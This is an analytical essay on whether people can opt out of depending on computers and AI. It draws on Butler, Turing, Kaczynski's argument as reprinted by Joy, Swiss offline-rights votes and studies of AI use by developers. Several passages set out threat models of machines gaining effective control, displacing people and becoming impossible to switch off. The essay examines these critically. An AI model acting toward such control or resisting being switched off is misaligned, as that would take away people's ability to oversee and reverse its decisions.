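# Can people opt out of dependence on machines, and does a mechanical view of the mind mean machines will dominate?

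## The two questions and the terms needed to judge them

People depend on a machine when giving it up would do them more harm than they can bear. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, writers have asked whether people are coming to depend on machines as a whole in this way, and whether anyone could still opt out once machines became capable enough. A second question, often raised with the first, is whether a mechanical view of the mind means machines will dominate. If thinking is only a physical process, machines could presumably do it too, and some writers have concluded that machines must eventually overtake people, push them out of their work and rule them. The two questions share a history but involve different arguments, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other.

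### Butler and Turing

Both questions appear in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to man determines what survives, as natural selection does among animals and plants. People were breeding their own successors, he wrote, by giving machines more and more self-regulating power, which would one day serve them as intellect serves us. Man would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected this to be fairly comfortable, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

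His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

The letter is satirical, but people have long repeated that inference, and it is faulty. Being unable to do without something shows that we depend on it, but not that it rules us. A town cannot do without its reservoir, for example, but is not ruled by it. Butler himself described machines as depending on people as much as people depended on them in 1863. To conclude that people serve machines, he also needed to show that the machines, and not the people tending them, decide what happens.

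In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that gave up its newer machines. Some four hundred years before the narrator arrives, a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would supplant mankind. The Erewhonians believed him, destroyed all machinery that had come into use in the previous 271 years (a figure reached through a series of compromises) and outlawed further invention. The narrator is imprisoned there, and his watch counts against him more than anything else. Even in the satire, the withdrawal is only partial, because the Erewhonians kept their older tools. They also withdrew together, under a law that prevented any one of them from gaining an advantage by returning to the banned machines.

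Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the theme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected machine thinking, once started, to soon surpass human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Citing *Erewhon*, he concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

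Turing gave reasons for thinking that machines would become cleverer than people, but none for thinking that cleverer machines would take control. In another BBC talk of the same year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. Scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant seriously.

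### The dependence argument

In the best-known modern version of the argument, people cannot simply turn the machines off. Most readers met it through two technologists. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The passage, as Joy gives it, starts from the assumption that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines then make their own decisions without human oversight, or people keep control of them.

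On the first supposition, machines gain control without anyone surrendering power or any machine seizing it. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until human beings can no longer intelligently make the decisions needed to keep it running. The machines are then in effective control. People cannot switch them off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

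Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only when they turn the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Over seventeen years, his bombs killed three people and wounded many others, including Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the acts murderous and criminally insane, and had felt that he might be the next target.

Joy thought the argument still needed an answer. He wrote that calling its author a Luddite did not refute it, and he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. The passage describes a familiar kind of failure, in which a complex system with many interacting parts responds to a change in ways that nobody intended. Joy's examples were the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, and the spraying of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. He also found that Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist who did not oppose technology,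 expected robots to succeed human beings. Joy then proposed that people relinquish the most dangerous technologies, that is, decide collectively not to develop them.

One can take the passage seriously without accepting the rest of Kaczynski's programme. *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) called for a revolution against the industrial system, which Kaczynski thought beyond reform. He wanted the system to break down early because the collapse of a bigger one would do more harm. But if stopping gets harder with time, that is at least as good a reason to keep alternatives in working order while it is still easy to do so as it is to seek an early breakdown.

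Gradual change can also seem reassuring. When Joy told Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company, that he worried about people merging with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In the dependence argument, getting used to the changes is how people become trapped. Both men could be right about the pace and still disagree about whether people could turn back afterward.

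The passage also considers what might happen if people keep control of the machines. The average person may then control a car or a personal computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true in his own day, but that better techniques would give the elite more control over everyone else and that the majority's work would no longer be needed. A ruthless elite might kill the rest. A humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out, and a soft-hearted one might look after them, providing wholesome hobbies and psychological treatment for the dissatisfied. In that last case people would be "reduced to the status of domestic animals". Butler had described a similar status for people in 1863, but with machines as the owners instead of other humans.

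The three endings are guesses about motives, and the passage offers no evidence for any of them. The structural point holds without them: a machine that remains under human control may still leave most people with no say and no way to opt out.

### Four words to keep apart

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from sliding between words that mean different things.

*Opting out* means stopping or refusing the use of computers, artificial intelligence or implants. The term can apply to a person, a group or a country, and whether opting out is possible may differ for each. *Dependence* means that stopping would cause more hardship than the user can bear. That hardship varies with circumstances, so dependence can come and go. People can also depend on a thing that has no aims.

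*Displacement* means that machines take over the roles through which people earn a living and influence events. *Domination* means that machines rather than people decide what happens, and that people cannot reverse this. The elite branch involves displacement without domination, since some people still decide. Butler mistakenly inferred domination directly from dependence.

### When a choice is real

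Even if people "can always switch it off," their dependence on a machine may not be voluntary. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argued in *The free market, force and choice* (2004) that freedom does not suffice for voluntariness. She was replying to defenders of the free market, who often hold that a bargain is voluntary as long as nobody's rights are violated. She defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because there is no alternative that is acceptable by an objective standard. This definition comes from her book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, as quoted in Hirose's review. In her standard example, a worker takes a dangerous, badly paid job because the alternative is starvation, so his choice is not voluntary even though nobody has coerced him.

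Two further cases from her book, which Colburn uses in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), show how freedom differs from voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and nobody stops her, but she would die on the way, so she stays. Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city behind a fence that nobody can cross. She likes it there and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is unfree to leave.

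Kaczynski's end state puts everybody in Daisy's position, because no one stops them from switching the machines off, but doing so would leave them in the equivalent of her desert. Figures for how many people use a technology cannot show whether those people are free of it, since they would count both Daisy and Wendy as residents.

Whether a person acts voluntarily depends on her reason for choosing, and so partly on her beliefs. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily even though the gun is empty. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that her bank has closed its counters has an alternative that does not help her. But beliefs do not determine which alternatives count as acceptable, so a man who regards champagne as the only acceptable drink is not forced to drink it.

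Bornschein, in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022), notes that Olsaretti gives no complete account of what makes an alternative unacceptable, though she would include any that meant going without food, water or shelter. Colburn sketches a threshold, on which an alternative is unacceptable if it involves a greater loss than one could reasonably expect a person to bear. He adds that each alternative must be judged on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is far better. By that rule, the convenience of a machine, however great, does not make people dependent on it.

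The economist Anthony de Jasay, writing in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, pointed out that people in a rich country may on average consider a certain minimum income only just acceptable, while people in a poor one would accept a tiny fraction of it. The same variation in standards could undermine any claim about what people "need" from their devices. A partial answer is to use a fixed standard (food, shelter, health, and the income to pay for them) and examine how circumstances change what people require to meet it. Where employers hire only online, a person without a connection loses wages that his grandfather would have kept, so abstaining costs him more regardless of what people consider acceptable.

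Colburn and Olsaretti also disagree over whether moral reasons can force a choice. Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser or to those whose welfare she treats as her own. Olsaretti, in her reply on *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), would also count the moral character of the options. For example, a doctor might be able to stop using a diagnostic machine without harm to herself but with some harm to patients she hardly knows. On Colburn's view she isn't forced to keep using it, but on Olsaretti's she might be. Many uses of machines in hospitals and public services are like this, so whether they count as forced can depend on which view one accepts.

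A *real choice* is one in which at least one alternative is acceptable, so that a person does not take an option only because there is no other. Finding that somebody lacks a real choice does not settle who must provide one. Bornschein accepts Olsaretti's definition for the sake of argument but denies that it commits libertarians to a publicly funded safety net, arguing that leaving a person without an alternative is not the same as interfering with her.

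### Four checks for any claimed way out

The first two checks below follow directly from Olsaretti's definition. The other two come from the fact that, over time, people forget how to use alternatives and others stop providing them.

1. An alternative exists, and the person knows of it.
2. Its cost is bearable, judged by itself and not against the convenience of the machine.
3. The skill or equipment needed to use it survives. The usual threat here is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through leaving its exercise to a machine.
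4. Other people's choices do not cancel it. The usual threat is a *network effect*: as more people use a technology, it becomes more valuable to each of them and staying out becomes more costly.

Suppose a woman wants to give up her smartphone. She uses it to find her way, talk to friends, approve payments and see when her employer wants her at work. A paper map and a simple telephone are alternatives for the first two uses. Whether she has an alternative for payments depends on the banks. If every bank available to her accepts approval only through an app, the first check fails for payments, and she doesn't need to apply the other checks to that use.

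The second check is whether opting out would harm her more than one could reasonably ask her to bear. A monthly trip to a bank branch is only a nuisance, but losing her job because the rota appears only in an app would be too much if she had no savings and could find no other work. The third check, which is easier to overlook, is whether she can use the alternatives. She has to be able to read the map, and somebody has to still run a network that her old handset works on.

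She can do least about the fourth, because other people's decisions may remove an alternative that was good when she made her choice. Her friends now arrange everything in a group chat, so unless one of them rings her, she hears about the evening afterwards. Her bank branch stays open only while enough customers come to the counter. Each customer who leaves raises the cost of serving each of the others, until the bank closes the branch.

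Whether she can give up her phone depends on what she uses it for. She can give it up for maps, probably for conversation, and perhaps not for earning wages. If she would keep it anyway because she likes it, she is in Wendy's position, and nothing forces her to keep it even where every check fails.

The same checks apply to a company or a country, but the burdens fall on different people. A government may find a withdrawal bearable even if some of its citizens would not.

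### The two arguments as premises

Set out in steps, the dependence argument runs as follows.

- **D1.** Machines come to make most decisions better than people do.
- **D2.** People therefore hand decisions over, one after another, without anyone meaning to give up power.
- **D3.** The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make.
- **D4.** Switching the machines off would then cost more than people could bear.
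- **D5.** Nobody halts the process, or keeps a working alternative, before D4 comes true.
- **Conclusion.** The machines are in effective control, and people can no longer opt out.

The argument needs D5, but Kaczynski did not state it. The Erewhonians are a fictional example of people who stopped in time. Kaczynski also wrote only that the human race "might easily" drift into this position, not that it would. D2 is unclear too, because it does not specify for whom the results are better or by what measure. A person can sensibly prefer a somewhat worse decision that she can reverse.

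The elite branch needs premises of its own.

- **E1.** People keep control of the large systems of machines.
- **E2.** That control lies with a small group.
- **E3.** The group no longer needs anyone else's work.
- **Conclusion.** What becomes of the majority depends on what the group wants.

The second argument starts from *reductionism*. Philosophers distinguish several kinds, but here the term means the view that intelligence consists entirely of physical parts and processes, and that these explain it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin lays out much of the argument in order to attack it.

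- **R1.** Intelligence is wholly a matter of physical parts and processes.
- **R2.** People can therefore build machines that do whatever a brain does.
- **R3.** Such machines will go on to surpass people.
- **R4.** Machines that surpass people will displace them.
- **R5.** Displacement ends in domination.
- **Conclusion.** If the mind is mechanical, machines will dominate.

Only R1 is a claim about the nature of mind. R2 and R3 are about engineering, and R4 and R5 are about economics and politics, so a person can accept R1 and reject any of the others without contradiction. Moravec's case for R4, which Joy quotes, depends heavily on conditions outside physics. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which competitors from the north almost wiped out after the isthmus of Panama rose. He argued that robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until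 human beings could not afford to live. But he was assuming a "completely free marketplace", and he thought taxes on the robots' output could support people in high style, perhaps for a long while.

The dependence argument also does not need R1. The philosopher John Searle, who was at the table when Joy first heard Kurzweil's predictions, objected that robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, D1 through D5 would be unaffected, because they require machines that decide well, whether or not those machines feel or understand anything. Nor would a proof that the mind is mechanical show that anyone had lost the ability to opt out. D4 is a claim about how hard opting out is, and people face this difficulty on a small scale whenever they try to draw a pension, board a train or see a doctor without a computer.

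## Living without computers: services, payments and the law

Most technology people now need for daily errands was optional when it arrived. In paragraph 127 of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski used the car to explain how such technology becomes necessary. A walking man could once go where he pleased at his own pace. The first cars did not take that freedom away. Nobody had to buy one, and anyone who did could travel faster and farther. As cars multiplied, drivers had to get licences and insurance and obey traffic rules, and walkers often had to stop at lights that mainly served cars. Towns also changed until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops, so they needed a car, or a bus whose route and timetable somebody else set. Kaczynski concluded that a technology which begins as an option "does not necessarily remain optional".

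Nobody forces the walker to do anything. He may still walk, but he can reach fewer useful places on foot. In Olsaretti's terms, he is free to walk but drives non-voluntarily, because walking no longer gets him to work.

Kaczynski's example of the car is sound, but it doesn't support the broader claims he went on to make. In paragraph 127, he claimed only that an optional technology becomes necessary in many cases. Two paragraphs later, he claimed that technology can never take a step back within a given society, and soon after, that no law or custom can hold it off permanently. But people who live above shops and beside a tram stop depend on cars much less than people in a suburb with neither, and planners and voters had some say in how each place grew.

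### Network effects

Part of the pressure to join comes from other users, through the network effect. A telephone system with ten subscribers allows 45 pairs of people to talk, and one with a hundred allows 4,950. As the system grows, staying out becomes harder because more of the people one wants to reach can be reached only by telephone.

People become dependent on a technology only when the alternative to it gets worse. A woman who writes letters loses nothing when the telephone improves, because her letters, judged on their own merits as Colburn proposed, are as acceptable as before. She is worse off when her friends stop answering them and the post office collects mail less often. Adoption figures don't distinguish between a technology improving and its alternative declining.

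### Why the last users lose the counter

The decay often occurs because a service's running costs do not fall when its use does. For example, a public counter might cost an office 300,000 a year in rent and wages, however many people use it.

| People using the counter | Cost per user per year |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 500 | 600 |

The counter costs the same in every row. When the first of the 10,000 users moves to the website, the cost per remaining user rises by about 0.003, too little to notice. When 501 remain, one more departure raises it by 1.20. Each person who left had a good reason and meant no harm, but together they have left 500 people with a service that a manager will find hard to defend.

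If the office charges those 500 the full cost of the counter, more of them will leave and the price will rise again. If it saves money by opening only two mornings a week, people who work those mornings can't use the counter. Sooner or later the counter closes, unless the law requires it to stay open. Its last users are probably the people who found it hardest to leave.

A law of that kind doesn't remove the cost of the counter, but it can spread it across everyone the office serves. If the office still serves 10,000 people, online or in person, the counter costs 30 per person, as it did at the start, plus the cost of the website. Whether that is a fair price for an option most people will never use is a political question, and several Swiss cantons have put a similar question to their voters.

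### The Swiss votes

Geneva was the first canton to add a right to "digital integrity" to its constitution. On 18 June 2023, 94.21% of its voters approved the new Article 21A. The Canton of Geneva's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022) gives everyone this right, which includes protection against the abusive processing of personal data, digital security, a right to be forgotten, and "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to an offline life.

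The official voting brochure from the Canton of Geneva (2023) explained that the new right would apply mainly to people's dealings with public administrations. An "offline life" would mean being able to disconnect and still obtain public services on paper, at a counter or by telephone. This is narrower than a right to live entirely without computers, which the phrase alone could suggest. The cantonal parliament had passed the text by 82 votes to none, with 6 abstentions.

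Neuchâtel followed on 24 November 2024, with an amendment whose title included the right to an offline life. The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Rapport d'information du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil* (2024) records 40,817 votes in favour and 3,789 against, or 91.51% yes. Turnout was 32.80%, so about three in ten registered voters voted for it. Parliament had been more divided, splitting 66 to 29 with 3 abstentions, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). The EDU, a small conservative Christian party, was the only party to recommend a no vote, because it objected to putting digital integrity on a level with physical and psychological integrity. The right is narrow here too, applying only to people's relations with the canton, as The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity* (2024) explained before the vote.

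In Zurich the Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns on digital rights, collected signatures for a broader initiative. It would also have protected people from judgement by machines and from digital tracking and analysis, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Its backers wanted people to be able to use bank accounts, patient records and public transport, and to write to the authorities, without an internet connection, according to de Boer's *The right to be offline*. The cantonal authorities warned that they would have to build costly parallel structures. On 30 November 2025 about 25% of voters supported the initiative. Just over 55% also rejected a more moderate counter-proposal, according to Immo Invest's *Zurich readjusts housing and transport policy* (2025).

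The results don't quite show that voters will protect offline life against the state but not against business, because the milder text also lost in Zurich and the politics differed between cantons. In Geneva and Neuchâtel, the parliament had adopted the amendment and few parties opposed it, which probably explains some of the very large yes vote. In Zurich, the authorities had raised the question of cost.

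In 2023 the Swiss parliament rejected a motion to add such a right to the national constitution. One member, Damien Cottier, argued that it would be "more symbolic than useful".

### Whether the rights bind

Cottier's objection depends on whether such a right makes an office do anything it would not have done anyway. There is little evidence on this for the Swiss articles. A parliamentary report from the Canton of Vaud, on a proposal for a similar article, described the principle as recent and not yet defined by case law. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo that judges would work out its meaning over time. Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline, so the vote gave an existing rule constitutional rank. A later government will find the rule harder to abandon, but it isn't clear that the vote gave anyone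 a service they didn't already have.

France offers better evidence that a court can make a government office provide an alternative to applying online. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on an interior ministry decision to accept certain immigration applications only online. According to Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, the court found no absolute constitutional right to a paper procedure. But it held that the administration must ensure normal access to public services by helping applicants who lacked digital tools or skills, and by finding another solution for anyone who still could not use the procedure because of their circumstances or the website's design. The court found the online-only requirement illegal because the ministry had not done this when it introduced it.

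That is a binding limit, and it shows that compulsion, at least, can be reduced. It mostly helps people who cannot use the website, and does very little for those who could but would rather not.

Other laws do protect people who simply prefer not to use computers. In 2021 the Belgian region of Wallonia passed a decree requiring all administrative procedures to remain available on paper to anyone who prefers it. In Spain, Article 14 of Law 39/2015 lets individuals choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically, though Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, points out that this right is conditional.

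Belgium has laws against a forced switch to digital services, but newer policies can override them, according to Dao (2026) in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*. Dao's example is a "Digital Brussels" plan that aimed for 100% online services. This gives some support to Kaczynski's view that legal barriers don't last, and it helps explain why Elise Degrave, a law professor at the University of Namur, wants the right in the Belgian constitution. Constitutions change too, but a law doesn't have to be permanent to help somebody who has to claim a benefit this year.

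The European Union aims to have all key public services online by 2030. The European Commission has promised that they will also always remain accessible in person, but Dao finds no EU regulation that obliges any administration to keep an offline channel. In practice, in-person access depends on each member state.

### The case for a right not to use the internet

Lawyers who argue for such a right have mostly tried to derive it from existing rights. Kużelewska and colleagues start from the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights has read to include personal autonomy. That could extend to deciding how much of one's life to conduct through digital systems. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive information, so a government that published the location of polling stations only on a website might be interfering with it.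 Article 14 forbids discrimination, and online-only services most disadvantage people who are old, disabled or poor.

*Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues, 2026) also cites the legal scholar Passaglia, who argues that if people have a right to use the internet, they also have a right not to. He bases this on an analogy with other rights, since courts already accept that freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent and that freedom of religion includes the freedom to have no religion.

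The analogy is weaker than it looks, because claiming a pension on paper requires a form and a clerk, which other people have to pay for, whereas staying silent requires nothing from anyone else. Laukyte makes a related point using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between freedom from interference and freedom to do something. The right not to deal digitally with the state is worded as a freedom from interference, but its purpose is to ensure that everyone can reach the state.

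If the purpose is access, equality is the better basis, and it favours people who cannot go online over those who merely don't want to. Kużelewska and colleagues would protect both groups, and they agree with another scholar that wanting to be offline for no particular reason is a valid use of freedom. That argument may well persuade a parliament, which can decide to fund the choice, but a court has less reason to order it. Article 8 applies only to sufficiently serious interference, and in 1986 the European Commission of Human Rights found that it gave no right to refuse to buy a school uniform. Someone who finds websites tiresome would probably also fall short of that threshold, but someone who lost a benefit might meet it.

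Critics object first to the cost. The Zurich authorities worried about paying for two systems indefinitely when hardly anyone uses one of them. That worry is more realistic than the critics' fear that modern administration would break down if everyone insisted on paper, since counters are at risk of closing because so few people insist on it.

Critics also ask where the right would stop, since a person might refuse electricity on the same principle, and whether companies could go "offline" to escape scrutiny. Supporters answer that the right would belong to individuals, so companies could not claim it. Individuals could waive it, and it would give way where a refusal harmed others. Some hard cases remain, and Kużelewska and colleagues accept that in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic, digital tools may temporarily be the only effective way to exercise certain rights.

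Another objection is that an offline route may deepen the exclusion it is meant to relieve. Terzis, whom they discuss, compares digital citizenship to schooling, which children have both a right and a duty to take up, so the state should teach people to use the internet rather than make it comfortable to stay offline. They reply that if the cure for digital exclusion is always more digitalisation, people have no alternative, and the right to go online becomes an obligation. Teaching helps a pensioner who wants to learn but does little for one who is losing her sight, and both need their pensions in the meantime.

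Legal scholars also dispute whether any of this amounts to a new right. Pascal Mahon, a law professor at the University of Neuchâtel, thinks the personal freedom in the federal constitution already covers digital integrity in general, while his colleague Florence Guillaume thinks the digital world has its own rules and dangers and needs its own right. Kużelewska and colleagues conclude that a separate human right to stay offline is unrealistic for now. They argue that it would not be universal, because only 39% of people in Africa have internet access, and that existing rights are enough in Europe.

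They may be enough for a judge, but a person who finds the service counter closed would have to sue to find out. A specific rule such as Wallonia's spares her the lawsuit, which matters more to her than whether the right is new.

### Banks, shops and cash

Nearly all of these guarantees bind the state, but most people deal with a tax office only a few times a year and with shops every week. Geneva's article applies mainly to public administrations, so a bank that closed its last branch in the canton would probably not infringe anyone's right to an offline life.

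There is a case for treating banks differently from public offices, because an unhappy customer can change banks but can't choose another tax office. However, a bank that keeps a counter open has to recover the 300,000 from its customers, while a competitor without counters can offer the online majority a better deal. Only a rule that applies to every bank removes that disadvantage. Kużelewska and colleagues suggest that banks, healthcare providers and utilities should offer non-digital access without extra fees or delay, possibly under regulation. For employment, they suggest a stronger right to disconnect from work messages outside working hours, and perhaps a right for staff to ask for non-digital ways of working where feasible.

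Payments have a network effect. Shops keep change in the till as long as enough customers pay in cash, and customers carry cash as long as enough shops accept it. On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters voted on two proposals to protect cash in the federal constitution. An initiative from the Swiss Freedom Movement failed with 45.61% in favour, while the government's counter-proposal passed with 73.39%. According to Le News, the initiative would have gone further by explicitly guaranteeing banknotes and coins and requiring banks to keep cash within easy reach of the public. Voters chose the version without that duty on banks, but the results don't show whether the duty was the reason.

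A guaranteed supply of banknotes is also of limited use to someone whose car park and chemist take only cards. In Zurich, Monica Amgwerd of the Pirate Party complained to a newspaper that Swiss public transport was abolishing its stamp cards. She thought the change discriminated against children, older people and anyone who pays in cash.

### Alternatives that exist only on paper

The usual mistake in judging whether people can opt out is to count alternatives that are officially offered but that they cannot use in practice. An office may list its services as available "online, by telephone or in person" when callers need a smartphone to receive a security code and the nearest counter is two hours away.

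According to Dao, Vietnamese authorities have required a digital identity account for all administrative procedures since July 2025. This includes procedures done in person, because the official at the counter has to verify the account. Someone who brings their documents to the office therefore still can't complete a procedure without a digital identity. In Hanoi, the authorities stopped accepting paper documents for 25 standard services in October 2025. Staff with scanners help people who still bring paper, and in rural areas volunteers help villagers use the online portals.

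Dao reports that about 30% of Vietnamese citizens, especially older people and those in remote areas, struggle to use the identity app or the national portal by themselves. The number comes from a news article, so it is only a rough guide. Many of these people will get the service they need if someone helps them, but they have not opted out, because they now depend on the helper as well as the machine. Some older people reach these services only through a smartphone that belongs to their children, and they forget the passwords.

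Statistics on digital skills don't show how many people are in this position. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe stated in 2023 that over 40% of Europe's population lacks basic digital skills. Many of those people presumably use a telephone every day, and some highly skilled people prefer to stay offline. The figure also doesn't measure how much people pay in fees and travel, or lose in missed discounts and unclaimed benefits, because they are offline. It would be more useful to follow people through particular errands and record whether they finished, how long it took and what they paid.

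Such a record would also help prevent the opposite mistake of treating every inconvenience as compulsion. Waiting a week for a letter is annoying, but most people can bear it.

### How far one person can get

Judged by the four checks, one person can give up computers for news and amusement almost anywhere, and for friendship if her friends cooperate. Whether she can do so for public services depends on where she lives, and she would manage better in Wallonia than in Hanoi. Her bank and shops can withdraw most of her alternatives to using a computer for commercial reasons, and the law protects her much less there than it does with public services. Few people could bear to lose all of these services at once, so giving up computers entirely is rarely a real choice for one person, even where giving up particular uses is.

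She still depends on computers when she stops using them herself, because the clerk who takes her paper form types it into one. EU data protection law gives her the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect her and are based solely on automated processing. But Laukyte notes that a human official may rely on automated tools to decide, and may serve mainly to make an automated process look legitimate.

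This limits how far her withdrawal can address the larger argument about dependence, that nobody keeps a working alternative until it is too late. Dao points out that paper forms and staffed offices are a safety net for everyone if an online system crashes or suffers a cyberattack. By that reasoning, the 500 people who use the counter help preserve a backup for the other 9,500, and 30 a head looks more like an insurance premium than a subsidy. But the counter is a backup only if the clerk can still process a form when the computers are down.

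## Refusing AI at work and keeping the skill to do without it

Whether a clerk can still process a form by hand depends partly on what work her employer has given her. Workers who refuse AI may lose pay or their jobs, and those who want to stop after using it for years may find that they no longer do the task well alone. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from software developers, who took up AI tools early, while the best-known evidence on lost skill comes from doctors.

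### Developers who would rather not stop

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered developers' reluctance to give up AI while studying how it affects their speed. In an experiment with data from February to June 2025, it had found that experienced developers of open-source software took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. The confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to see whether the effect had changed with newer tools.

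Fifty-seven developers took part, ten of whom had been in the first experiment. They listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks. The developers earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment.

AI changed task time by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

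METR calls these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with the missing developers and tasks, so the true saving is likely to be larger than the estimates. The pay cut probably also put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

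Some press coverage went further than this. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. The experiment did run, and METR thought the selection affected only a minority of developers and of tasks, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that most developers had refused. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of participants who withheld some tasks, not the share of developers who refused to join.

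The experiment also doesn't show that anyone had lost the ability to program without AI. The participants had a median of ten years' experience and completed many tasks unaided. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but someone who feels that way can still walk. Under Colburn's rule that each alternative must be judged on its own merits, disliking the slow way because the fast way is much better counts as a preference, not dependence.

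### What refusal costs someone paid by output

Refusing AI can lower a worker's income even if using it is only a preference. Suppose two equally good workers are paid a fixed price per task, and only one uses AI. If AI cuts the time per task by a fraction *s*, the worker without it earns (1 − *s*) times as much per hour as the other. The table applies this formula to the figures from METR's two experiments and to one participant's remark that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

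| Change in task time with AI | Refuser's hourly earnings, compared with the user's | Hours the refuser must work to match the user's 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +19% (early 2025) | 119% | 34 |
| −4% (new developers) | 96% | 42 |
| −18% (returning developers) | 82% | 49 |
| −90% (20 hours cut to 2) | 10% | 400 |

With the tools of early 2025, workers who refused AI did better than those who used it. The last row covers hand-picked tasks, not a whole job. If a job has ten tasks that each take 20 hours, and AI cuts one of them to 2 hours but doesn't change the rest, a worker who refuses AI needs 200 hours and one who uses it needs 182. The worker who refuses therefore earns 91% as much.

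These are comparisons with a colleague, and someone can earn less than a colleague and still earn enough to live on. As long as the price per task stays the same, the refuser earns what she did before anyone used AI, but she earns less if the price falls. Suppose both workers used to earn $50 an hour, and competition among AI users pushes the price down until those users earn $50 an hour again. The refuser now earns $41 an hour if AI saves 18% of the time, and $5 if it saves 90%. She could probably live on $41 but hardly on $5. In the second case, other people's choice to use AI would have stopped her old way of working from paying enough, though she had changed nothing herself.

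### Employers that require AI

Most employees are not paid by the task, but an employer can still count their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months. His measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it goes into the product.

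He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, doubling after roughly nine months. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the researchers are confident that AI raised output but not of the exact amount. They also think the company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on how much AI anyone could use. Even so, a developer there who carried on as before would have ended up with about half the output of a colleague who had doubled hers, by the measure management had chosen.

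Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never appear in the logs of the two AI tools that the company tracked. Some of them may have left before the tools arrived, because the records start more than a year before the logs do, and others may have used tools that the company didn't track. The figure therefore doesn't show that a fifth of the engineers refused AI and kept their jobs.

A developer who wrote all her own code would still have had to deal with AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-made, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review covered more of the work than they did. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so the code had not obviously got worse, but fewer people had read it closely.

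Other employers have explicitly required workers to use AI. He and colleagues note that the e-commerce company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. They also cite surveys in which 70% to 90% of developers use AI. Those surveys would not distinguish developers who like the tools from those who use them because they fear dismissal.

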